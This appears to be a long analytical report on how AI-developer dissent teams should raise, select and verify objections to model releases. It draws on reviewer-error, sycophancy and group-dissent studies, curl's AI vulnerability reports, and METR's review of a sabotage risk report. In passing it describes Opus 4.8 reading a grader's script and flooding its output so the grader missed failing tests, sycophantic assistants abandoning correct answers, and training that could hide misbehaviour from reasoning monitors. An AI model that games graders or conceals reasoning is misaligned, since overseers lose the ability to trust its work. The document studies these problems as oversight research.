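Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the questions and will choose the same wrong option by chance on another 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, the score is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more than expected from their accuracy, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, as well as its final answer.

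Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, and that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a simpler measure, which was how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. With four options and random errors, that would happen a third of the time. On one set of questions, it happened 60% of the time. Errors were more similar between models that had the same developer or basic architecture, and between more accurate models. Some of this similarity may be because certain wrong answers are more tempting, which would also affect people.

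Written reviews show a similar pattern. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. Both criticisms made the same point about the same thing in about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with 3% of pairs from two people. Agreement among three AI reviewers on an objection should therefore count for less than agreement among three people who reached it separately.

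Using several models still helps. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested six models with the same review software. The best one found 71.6% of the seeded errors, and all six together found 83.3%. Litvak's increase from 71 to 93 catches was larger, but the eleven systems on the leaderboard made 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates. Litvak did not check how many of the comments were correct, so their precision is unknown.

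These benchmarks may also hide the most important blind spots. Nguyen and colleagues used one model to generate the errors and another to filter them, and they warn that this may favor mistakes that language models easily detect. Zubeldia and colleagues also used models to plant their errors. A kind of flaw that no current model would generate is unlikely to appear in such a test, so the measured recall will be too high. People should write at least some of the planted errors, preferably based on mistakes that reached a published system card.

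### Favoring related models and agreeing with the user

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models better at recognizing their own writing also favored it more strongly. Some recent Claude models still show slight self-preference in Anthropic's tests. Zubeldia and colleagues used judges from three developers to decide whether a review had found a planted error, which limits the influence of any one model family.

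Models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested five AI assistants. They gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it, and they often abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them. Those models are old, and the size of the effect may have changed, but any sycophancy makes it easier for a developer to talk an assistant out of a valid objection.

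Sycophancy can also mislead a dissent team. If a dissenter tells an assistant that a model is unsafe and asks for proof, the assistant may confidently offer a weak objection. The team can check for this by asking about the same evidence in a fresh session, without revealing which answer it wants. If the objection appears only when the dissenter asks for it, the team has learned little about the model under review.

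### Objections for assistants and objections for people

AI assistants are best suited to objections that they can settle by comparing two records, such as a percentage in a system card and the test results, or a model's account of a job and the log. The work is tedious, assistants find most wrong numbers planted to test them, and a person can usually verify a reported mismatch quickly.

AI assistants can also criticize methods. The best system that Nguyen and colleagues tested found 85% of planted flaws in experimental design and analysis, but only 47% of small mathematical edits. Zubeldia and colleagues reported high scores for mathematics, and the results probably differ because the two studies used different errors and instructions. A team should therefore test its own assistant on flaws planted in safety documents before deciding what to trust it with.

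People matter more when an objection depends on judgment or on knowledge that isn't in the files. When Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of the same papers, people wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, including its novelty. In Kim and colleagues' study, three AI reviewers together criticized 83% of the parts of a paper that a human reviewer criticized, but made only 46% of the same criticisms. An assistant may direct a dissenter to the right test but miss what is wrong with it. Someone who has run the test before may know, for instance, that a score of zero usually means the software crashed.

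People should also take the lead on missing evidence. Mythos Preview did notice a missing test in the Opus 4.8 draft, but it had staff discussions to compare the draft with. Before seeing a draft, human dissenters could give an assistant a similar basis for comparison by listing the evidence they would need to consider a release safe. The assistant could then search for each item. None of these experiments tried that or showed that people are good at noticing omissions. Litvak had no human reviewers for comparison, and the auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' experiment missed most of the flaws even with AI help.

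## Do groups change their decisions when the dissent is assigned or comes from a machine?

An approver can hear a correct objection and still make the same decision. Psychologists have studied how groups respond to a dissenter for decades, and researchers have recently begun to put AI in that role. None of their experiments involved decisions about training or releasing AI models.

### An assigned opponent or none

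In a laboratory study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared ways for groups to make strategic business decisions. Some groups worked towards a consensus. Others used devil's advocacy, in which some members criticize a plan that the rest have drawn up. The devil's advocacy groups produced better recommendations, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily.

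Other early research also favored having an opponent. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task and compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which opponents must also build a rival plan on opposite assumptions. The devil's advocacy groups identified better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

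These results support having a dissent team instead of none, but they do not show whether an assigned opponent works as well as someone who really disagrees.

### An assigned opponent or a sincere one

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested this by keeping the arguments the same and changing only what people believed about the person making them. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that the researchers had written in advance but presented as coming from three other people. On the first ballot, two of the three agreed with the participant that compensation should be low, and the third either agreed or argued for a high sum. Some participants learned that this was the dissenter's real opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The participants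 then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these, separating original thoughts from paraphrases of what the participants had read.

In earlier work, a devil's advocate had mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether this was because nobody knew what the devil's advocate really thought. In one version of the experiment, people knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned position, in another they knew that the devil's advocate disagreed with it, and in a third they didn't know the devil's advocate's real opinion. Authentic dissent did better than all three versions, as measured by the number and quality of solutions people came up with.

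One of the versions that did worse used a dissenter who sincerely held the dissenting view but had also been assigned to argue it. Appointing an employee who already opposes a release to a dissent team might therefore weaken that employee's influence, if the approver starts to see the objections as part of the employee's job. But Nemeth's experiments measured people's thoughts and solutions, so they cannot show how much a final decision would change.

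*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment on how groups look for information before they decide. The participants were 201 employees and managers from companies and public organizations, in groups of three. The researchers created genuine dissent by grouping people who favored different options, and contrived dissent by using a devil's advocate. They then measured how far each group looked for information that supported the option it already preferred. Genuine dissent reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. An approver makes a similar choice about what information to seek when deciding whether to order another test that might delay the release.

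Genuine disagreement can also improve the decision itself. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a hiring decision with four candidates. In a hidden profile task, each member has only some of the facts, and those facts point to the wrong option. The group can find the right one only by combining what its members know. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever succeeded. Groups that started with a disagreement did better, even if every member's first choice was wrong, so a dissenter can help by making the group reconsider.

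### Why sincerity might matter

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a majority's power comes from being unanimous, so a single challenger, even a mistaken one, makes it easier for others to disagree. She also says that a sincere dissenter makes people think harder about their own position, while someone playing a role does not.

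The first effect requires only a break in unanimity, which an assigned dissenter or a machine could perhaps provide. The second requires a dissenter who can be persuaded. If an approver answers an objection well, a sincere dissenter will either accept the answer or explain why it fails, and the approver learns something either way. A devil's advocate has to keep objecting whatever the answer is, so the approver has less reason to take the next objection seriously.

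Sincerity probably matters less when the approver can check the objection. Nobody could look up how much compensation Nemeth's claimant deserved, but in the invented case of the 500 coding jobs, the approver can open the 11 logs, whoever found them. The approver may well care whether the person objecting believes the objection when it is a matter of judgment, such as whether an error rate of 2% is acceptable. None of these experiments compared objections that can be checked with objections that rest on judgment.

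### AI as the devil's advocate

An AI assistant told to object is an assigned dissenter, and the group usually knows it. Its advantage is that no member of the group has to become unpopular by objecting.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, tested an LLM in this role with 350 people in 120 groups, which started with three members each. Each group predicted whether each of eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions and then saw one from RiskComp, an AI model. After a discussion they predicted again, and the majority's prediction became the group's decision.

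The researchers had built a weakness into RiskComp by removing Black defendants with relatively few earlier offenses from its training data. In the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others. Groups therefore did best if they doubted it on the kind of defendant missing from its training data and trusted it on the rest, but nobody had told them which kind was missing.

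Some groups had no devil's advocate. The rest had one of four versions based on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. Each version challenged either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority view, and either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout the discussion. The versions that took part throughout challenged each new message that gave reasons for the position they had to oppose.

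Only the interactive devil's advocate that challenged RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than having none. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which for a yes-or-no prediction is at most about seven percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.002 to 0.269, so the true effect could be close to zero. Because the experiment tested four versions, one such result could also be luck. Most of the gain came from familiar cases, although groups most needed a challenge on unfamiliar defendants, where no version reliably stopped them from following RiskComp's wrong predictions.

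Chiang and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the devil's advocate had RiskComp's predictions but no information about the data RiskComp was trained on. It could raise the possibility that RiskComp was biased, but it had no evidence of bias. An assistant given only a draft system card would have the same problem.

Challenging the majority had no significant effect on accuracy. The arguments may have been unconvincing, or they may have shaken people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive devil's advocate opposed the majority than when it opposed RiskComp. An assistant in a release meeting might therefore do better to challenge a claim in the risk report than to tell the people present that they are wrong, although one experiment with an old model is weak evidence for this. Some participants, including one who told the others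 to "Let the devil dance by its own", stopped listening when the devil's advocate repeated itself.

### Groups with unequal power

The groups in that experiment had no hierarchy, which is much of what makes dissent difficult at work. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 people into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group decided whom to promote and which contractor to choose. Background information led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bolder one. Participants believed the seniors controlled a quarter of the junior's pay, although everyone received the full amount.

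Each group held one discussion without AI and one in which GPT-4o posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 with the AI, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Juniors' satisfaction rose more than seniors'. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can disagree without being punished, did not change significantly. One junior liked no longer being the only person with a different opinion.

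*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 96 people in 24 groups. These seem to be the original 12 groups plus 12 new ones, since the juniors' safety scores with AI counterarguments and several interview quotations are the same in both papers. The two papers should therefore not count as independent evidence that the counterarguments help.

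The new condition gave the junior a private channel to the AI. The AI paraphrased the junior's message and posted it as its own, mixed with counterarguments it wrote itself. The seniors did not know about the channel. This made juniors feel worse, although the researchers had expected it to protect them. Their average psychological safety was 3.17, compared with 4.25 without AI. Their satisfaction with the outcome was 3.25, compared with 5.08 among juniors in groups where the AI only made its own arguments.

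The interviews help explain why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Ignoring an AI's own argument hurts nobody's feelings, but this AI was passing on the juniors' views, and they knew that the group was ignoring them. The juniors also had to wait for the AI's turn to speak, and one complained that the AI had made an idea sound too formal. Only 12 juniors used the channel, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

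An employee worried about their career might want an AI assistant to present their objection in the same way. This would hide who raised it, but it would also give the approver an easy reason to dismiss it, and the employee could not defend it without revealing that it was theirs. If dissenters need protection, the company has to protect them in another way.

Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, and Lee and colleagues write that AI counterarguments left decisions largely unchanged. The tasks had no correct answer, so the study could not measure whether listening to the junior would have improved the groups' decisions.

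### More facts, same decisions

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups, most with five members, to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. In this hidden profile task, the facts each member received made one city, Myloria, look best, but the full set of 30 facts showed that the best answer was another, Eldoron.

In some groups, GPT-4o served as a facilitator, managing the discussion without taking a side. It posted every 90 seconds, asked quiet members by name what they knew, and kept a list of pros and cons. Other groups had a human facilitator, a single reminder to share information, or no help. Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one fact in 61% of the AI groups and 39% of the groups without help.

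But the groups with the AI did not choose better. They chose Eldoron, the right answer, 23% of the time, compared with 31% for groups without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If each group had added up the pros and cons its members mentioned, Eldoron would have won in 63% of the groups with the AI and 60% of those without. Most groups therefore had enough information to choose correctly but did not use it. They gave extra weight to facts about Myloria, the city every member had favored at the start. In the same way, an approver could hear every serious objection to a release and still judge them all by a conclusion reached before the meeting.

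AI did improve decisions when it had more information than the people did. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) gave 81 teams a hidden profile task. Teams chose more accurately than all-human teams when their AI teammate had all the relevant information. When the AI had only part of it, like everyone else, teams did no better than all-human teams, and members trusted the AI less. No assistant will have all the relevant information about a new model, but this result is another reason to give it access to the primary evidence.

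### What people like and what helps them

Surveying participants is a poor way for a company to choose a dissent process, because the version that helps most may get low ratings. In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, the most accurate groups, whose devil's advocate kept challenging RiskComp, rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information less useful than groups with no devil's advocate did (3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41). They had written far more than those groups, and the constant argument may have made them feel they were doing badly.

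People can also prefer a process that has little measurable effect. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two Google DeepMind studies with 879 participants. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among charities, and their choices affected $7,200 in real donations. The second study compared two kinds of AI facilitator with none. Neither kind significantly increased agreement, possibly because most groups already agreed closely. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt that it included everyone, but facilitators did not make members' shares of the conversation more equal.

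The lack of a gain in agreement hardly counts against using AI in a dissent team, because such a team isn't trying to create agreement. The facilitators also changed where the money went, which is more relevant. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one facilitator and 3.8 points less with the other. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them in summaries. This analysis was exploratory, so the exact numbers may not hold up. But even an assistant that only summarizes a debate could influence a release decision without the people in the meeting noticing.

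Someone who controls an AI critic can also protect favorite ideas from it. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026), 45 design students worked alone to improve a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, a third reviewed their own work and a third followed written instructions for imagining objections from the people affected. The rest received such objections from an AI agent in a deliberately adversarial tone.

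Students who faced the agent edited an average of 1.9 ideas, compared with 1.6 for those with written instructions and 0.5 for those who reviewed their work unaided. The difference between the agent and the instructions was not significant, so a good checklist may provide much of the benefit. However, the agent group rewrote six ideas, while the instructions group rewrote one and the unaided group none. No group reported a major change of direction, and no independent judges rated the designs.

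Eleven of the 15 students who used the agent marked ideas they did not want it to challenge further, including the use of a chatbot. Approvers with the same option would probably protect the claims they were most attached to, so the dissent team should decide what the assistant examines. Some students also felt more confident because their ideas had survived the agent's criticism. An approver could make the same mistake by treating a session with an AI critic as proof that the evidence is sound.

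### From paid strangers to release reviews

Most of these discussions lasted five to twenty minutes, and many took place by text between strangers with little reason to care about the result. Reviewers of an AI model have more time and know the subject, so they can judge an objection by its content and may depend less on whether the dissenter seems sincere. They also work together repeatedly, so an assigned dissenter whose objections keep proving correct can gain credibility that there isn't time to build in a single session.

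Expertise also makes it easier to explain an objection away, and commercial stakes give approvers a reason to. The groups in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment held on to their preference for a fictional city even though they had formed that preference minutes earlier and had no money at stake. An approver may have spent months preparing a release that investors and customers expect. Hierarchy is also stronger in a company than in Lee and colleagues' study, where the most a junior could lose was a small bonus. Assigned or machine dissent will therefore probably change approvers' minds less often than it changed participants' minds.

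The AI in these experiments was also much weaker than current models. A better assistant with access to the evidence could make specific objections instead of asking general questions, and it would probably repeat itself less. But the senior ignored the AI's messages because an AI had written them, and better arguments may not overcome that objection.

None of these experiments compares an AI objection with the same objection from a person who believes it. A developer could make that comparison by adapting Nemeth's method to old release decisions. Experienced reviewers would receive the same objection and evidence, but some would believe the objection came from an AI assistant, others from an assigned dissenter, and the rest from a colleague who opposed the release. The developer would then count how many in each group asked for another test or voted to delay.

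## Who should select the objections that go forward?

An AI assistant can write hundreds of objections to a release in an afternoon, while a dissent team may have time to check only a few dozen. Whoever chooses those few dozen decides which objections the approver sees. The approver can question a weak objection but can't ask about one that someone has already dropped.

### How AI selected transcripts from Opus 4.8's training

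AI developers already rely on this kind of selection. For the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is scored. Tools based on Opus 4.7 summarized the transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

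People could not have screened all 300,000 transcripts alone. Anthropic reports spending over a hundred hours of expert time on the whole alignment assessment, and even 200 hours would allow only 2.4 seconds per transcript. The AI screening also found the model's speculation about graders, which occurred in only about 0.1% of training episodes. Someone reading 50 random transcripts would have had about a 5% chance of seeing it even once.

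The rating is the weak point, because a pattern that Opus 4.7 overlooks will get a low score. Anthropic does not specify how many transcripts the researchers read in this review, how they chose them, or whether they read any with low scores. It reports no clear cases of deception unrelated to the task and no sign of unexpected coherent goals, but these findings depend heavily on what the AI passed over.

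The model under review can also influence what an AI selector sees. Anthropic's monitoring caught one case in which an AI grader read only the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's transcript and sent the model back to work if it saw failing tests. Opus 4.8 opened the grader's script and decided that the grader was wrong. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced a large amount of clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare, but a dissent team that lets an assistant select from excerpts should know which parts of the record the assistant never reads.

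### Overload at curl

Software maintainers have already received more AI-written objections than they can comfortably check. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* (2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw in curl, and a small team decides which reports are real. The team used to confirm more than 15% of reports. In 2025, as people sent in reports that AI had made up, the rate fell below 5%, and at the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

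Even then, AI could find real problems. Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the team finished working through 809 possible problems found by two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, and that about 15% were real.

Since March 2026, nearly all the reports have been worth reading, which has made the overload worse. By April, the confirmation rate was back at 15–16% and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025 (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). About ten a day arrived during one week in October, according to a later issue of *Daniel's week* (2026). By then, every report of the previous few months had involved AI. Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) described them as typically accurate but much too long.

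Ignoring the reports would have been dangerous. In October, curl brought a release forward because one report had revealed "a rather significant flaw", and fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities at the same time (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Engineers at Aisle, a security company, had used AI to find 35 of the vulnerabilities that curl published over about a year, more than any other group or individual had found (Stenberg, 2026, *A curl audit by Aisle*).

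A sound report also takes longer to handle than an obviously false one. The slides for Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) estimate that each sound report takes hours to days. They also cite an example from Contrast Security, a vendor, in which an AI scan of a large application cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing those findings at half an hour each would have cost $128,000 in labor.

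The latest batch shows why a team cannot let the assistant alone decide what matters. On November 5, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last was completely wrong, because its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases but usually misjudged its importance. Its severity ratings hardly helped with sorting, because it rated 44 of the 45 "low", including four of the five confirmed vulnerabilities.

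Stenberg adds that human reporters are also bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability. Curl's maintainers sort the reports, and they know how people use the software. A dissent team might make its assistant more selective by limiting how many objections the assistant can submit, as Kim and colleagues did with their AI reviewers.

### An invented example with 400 objections

Suppose an assistant raises 400 objections to a release. Twelve are serious, meaning they are correct and would justify a delay, but nobody yet knows which. The team has time to check 40.

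Suppose 12 of 400 objections are serious. If the review team picks 40 at random, it will find 1.2 serious objections on average (40 × 12 ÷ 400). If the AI assistant ranks all 400 and puts half of the serious ones in its top 40, the team will find 6 by reviewing those 40.

The team could instead take the assistant's top 20 and let human dissenters choose 20 of their own without seeing the ranking. Suppose each set contains 4 serious objections. The team finds 7 if one of these is in both sets, but only 5 if three are, which is worse than relying on the assistant alone.

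| How the team fills its 40 places | Serious objections found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.2 on average |
| AI's top 40 | 6 |
| 20 human and 20 AI picks, with one serious objection in both | 7 |
| 20 human and 20 AI picks, with three serious objections in both | 5 |
| AI's top 30 and 10 random picks | 5.2 on average |

The human picks replace places 21 to 40 in the assistant's ranking, which contained 2 serious objections. The human picks are therefore worth including only if they add more than 2 serious objections that the assistant's top 20 missed. Even a dissenter with excellent judgment adds little if the assistant would have made the same choices. Overlap frees a few places for further checks, so the loss would be slightly smaller in practice.

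The last row is for a case where one of the objections ranked 31 to 40 is serious. Ten random picks from the other 370 objections would include about 0.2 serious ones on average, so with the random share the team would find about 0.8 fewer serious objections.

### Does seeing the AI's list first change what people notice?

The mixed list works only if people and the assistant choose differently. If dissenters read the assistant's ranking first, they may choose more of the objections it ranks highly.

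Some evidence comes from usability testing, in which evaluators watch people use a product and note where they struggle. *Beyond One User and One Model* (Wang and Kuang, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments by Kuang and others on when an AI should offer suggestions to evaluators. When the suggestions came before the evaluators' own analysis, they triggered confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for a view one already holds. Later suggestions helped evaluators check their work and increased their trust in the AI.

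Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found a similar effect with shopping. In their study, 278 people rated four products, including dog leashes and garbage bags, first from a description, then after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews, and again after seeing the other. The AI summary influenced people more when they saw it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order. Participants also tended to underestimate how much the summary had swayed them, so asking dissenters whether the AI's list influenced them would not be a reliable check. If the result carries over to safety evidence, dissenters should make their own list before seeing the AI's.

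A study of advertising complicates this, because AI findings made people report more problems. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company checks AI-generated video ads for scenes that show the product incorrectly. On 60 ads, reviewers who could see an AI judge's findings marked 58% of scenes as incorrect. Two people who later reviewed the same ads without the findings marked 26% on average. One of them had reviewed the ads both ways, and marked 57% with the findings and 19% without.

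Some of the extra marks may have been mistakes. Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products, but only 46% of its flags were right on a separate set of scenes that people had labeled without seeing its output. The 60 ads came from a round of 120, which Agarwaal and colleagues think probably had more defective scenes than the labeled set. But the round had no independent labels, so the number of correct marks is unknown.

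The problems that the AI had not flagged are more relevant to selection. On scenes that several people reviewed with the AI's findings on screen, 26 of the 29 unflagged product problems were each marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 flagged ones. The unflagged problems may have been harder to see, some may not have been real, or the AI's list may have drawn attention away from them. Whatever the reason, a dissent team should be wary of forwarding only the objections that two members support, because among these ad reviewers that rule would have removed nearly all the problems people had found without the AI's help.

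None of these experiments tested whether safety reviewers overlook serious objections after reading an AI's list. But having reviewers write their own list first takes little effort, so the precaution seems worthwhile even if the effect turns out to be small.

### Four ways to select

If humans select the objections, they can explain their choices to the approver. Skimming 400 one-line objections at 30 seconds each takes three hours and 20 minutes, which is manageable. Skimming 4,000 takes more than 33 hours, and attention fades long before that. The ad reviewer who worked both with and without AI findings marked 25% of scenes as wrong in the first 20 ads reviewed without them, but 12% in the last 20, while the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings, the reviewer's rate stayed between 50% and 61%.

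If an AI assistant selects the objections, the team can cover far more material, and for hundreds of thousands of transcripts there is no practical alternative. But an assistant that underrates some kind of objection will probably do so in every review. If it also shares a blind spot with the model under review, it may leave out the objections that matter most. The person who writes its instructions can also influence the selection, deliberately or not.

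A third way is for people and the assistant to list objections separately before the team merges the lists. Some evidence suggests that the lists would differ. In a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 46.6% of responding committee members agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. These are opinions rather than counts of real flaws, but they fit the experiments with planted errors.

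Ideally, dissenters would write their objections before the assistant produces any, because people who only pick from the assistant's 400 objections cannot add one that is missing from them. Each side should also have a fixed number of places on the merged list. If the assistant reranked that list, its ranking would also decide which human objections go forward.

A large overlap between the two lists can lead a team to underestimate how many serious objections it has missed. A standard way to estimate a total from two independent searches is to multiply the number each found and divide by the number both found. In the example, each list has 4 serious objections and 3 are on both, so the estimate is 4 × 4 ÷ 3, or about 5. The real total is 12. The estimate is too low because the people and the assistant were looking for the same kinds of problem, so their lists are not independent.

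The fourth way is to reserve a share of places for objections drawn at random from those that nobody selected. It is the only one of the four that gives an objection a chance when people and AI both underrate it, but that chance is small. Suppose the team checks the assistant's top 40 and then finds time for 10 of the 360 discarded objections, 6 of which are serious. The chance that the sample includes at least one serious objection is

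1 − (350/360 × 349/359 × 348/358 × 347/357 × 346/356 × 345/355) ≈ 0.16

The product in brackets is the chance that all six fall outside the sample. The team therefore has only about a 16% chance of learning that the ranking missed anything, so finding ten harmless objections in the sample is no reason to trust the ranking. To raise that chance to 50%, the team would have to check about 39 discarded objections, which would nearly double its work.

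Random draws become more useful over many reviews. Across ten reviews with the same numbers, the chance of finding at least one serious discarded objection would be about 82%. Reserving a share for random draws is therefore mainly a way to measure the selection method over time. The team has to check every objection it draws, including those that look silly, because otherwise it will only be measuring its own preferences again.

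When the list of objections is short enough to skim, the best choice seems to be for people and AI to select separately, with a few more objections drawn at random, provided the two selections turn out to have little overlap. A team can measure the overlap by comparing the selections after checking them. When there are hundreds of thousands of transcripts, AI has to make the first cut, so it is particularly important that people read some of the transcripts it rated harmless.

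### Who decides what counts as serious?

The instructions an assistant gets about what to rank highly can matter as much as the choice of assistant. Anthropic's tools looked for behavior that was "surprising or concerning". A familiar problem that gets slightly worse with each model might not surprise anyone but could still be a good reason to delay a release.

curl's maintainers set their own criteria, and they have been making them stricter. They now class more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs, so the low confirmation rate for Anthropic's 45 reports partly reflects the higher bar. There are good reasons for this. AI tools often find combinations of settings that no real application would use, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, and treating each one as a vulnerability makes work for everybody without protecting users. But the maintainers were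 also exhausted. An AI developer in a hurry could raise its own bar in the same way, then report that serious objections had become rarer.

curl does not have complete control over the result. The team considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but decided against it because the public catalog of software vulnerabilities has an appeals process. If curl refused to list a real vulnerability, someone else would. A dissenter at an AI company could have a similar right to ask an outside evaluator to reconsider an objection that the team had ranked too low.

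The dissent team should write down the criteria for selecting objections before it sees the assistant's objections, so that nobody can adjust the criteria to exclude an awkward one. People who want the release to go ahead should not set the criteria. The main criterion could be whether the case for approval would fail if the objection were correct. Ease of checking is a poor criterion by itself, because it favors objections about wrong numbers over objections about missing tests. A missing test may be the best reason to wait, even if it leaves nothing to check.

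The assistant should also group related objections before ranking them. If an assistant had separately scored the two kinds of evidence about early stopping in the Opus 4.8 draft, it might have discarded both. Grouping would also stop several versions of one objection from filling the list.

### Keeping the discarded objections

curl keeps rejected reports public. It already aimed to disclose every report after dealing with it, and since October 26, 2026, it has asked people to file all but the most serious ones publicly from the start. As Stenberg describes in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), each report carries a label while the maintainers assess it, followed by one for its severity. A report that they consider harmless gets the label "vuln:NONE", but anyone who offers a convincing argument can have it reassessed. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also commits the team to explaining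 why it rejects a report. None of this reduces the work that each report requires, though Stenberg hopes more people will share it.

An AI developer could not publish every objection, since some would reveal ways to misuse a model or get around its safeguards. It could instead keep an internal log that the Board and outside evaluators can search. Each entry would record who or what raised the objection, who or what discarded it, and why. Objections that were never checked need a different label from those that were checked and found wrong.

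The log would let the team correct its mistakes. An objection that ranked 200th in March might deserve attention in April after a new test result, so the assistant could search the old entries whenever evidence changed. If a released model later caused an incident, the team could check whether anyone had predicted it. The team would need better ways of raising objections if nobody had, or a different way of ranking them if the assistant had predicted the incident but ranked the objection 200th.

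The approver should also know how many objections the team left out. A report of six confirmed objections is less reassuring if another 360 are still unread.

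## Who should check an objection against the primary evidence?

An objection that survives selection may still be wrong, and so may the developer's answer to it. Someone has to check both against the primary evidence, most of which is on the developer's own computers. METR has described in detail its attempt to do this for Anthropic's risk reports. It was judging whether the reports supported their conclusions, and most of the models were already in use by the time it finished. A dissent team would have to do much the same work before a release.

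### An answer that changed when METR asked for details

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4, had two reviewers, Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR. Both saw evidence beyond the published text (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, but doubted parts of the argument and the evidence.

METR worked on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) for about ten weeks from August 20, 2025. According to the review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of the Stress-Testing team's critique, sample data from alignment tests, and a Slack channel for questions. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one.

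One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalized the model for mentioning misbehavior in its written reasoning. A model trained with such penalties might learn to leave these thoughts out, which would hide them from people monitoring its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer may have been an honest mistake, but a reviewer who accepted it would have passed a doubtful premise on to the approver.

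METR could not test every answer this way. It had no means of verifying Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in algorithms. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers. Such interviews are a good way to catch a misleading answer, but METR had done only one by the time it published. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's.

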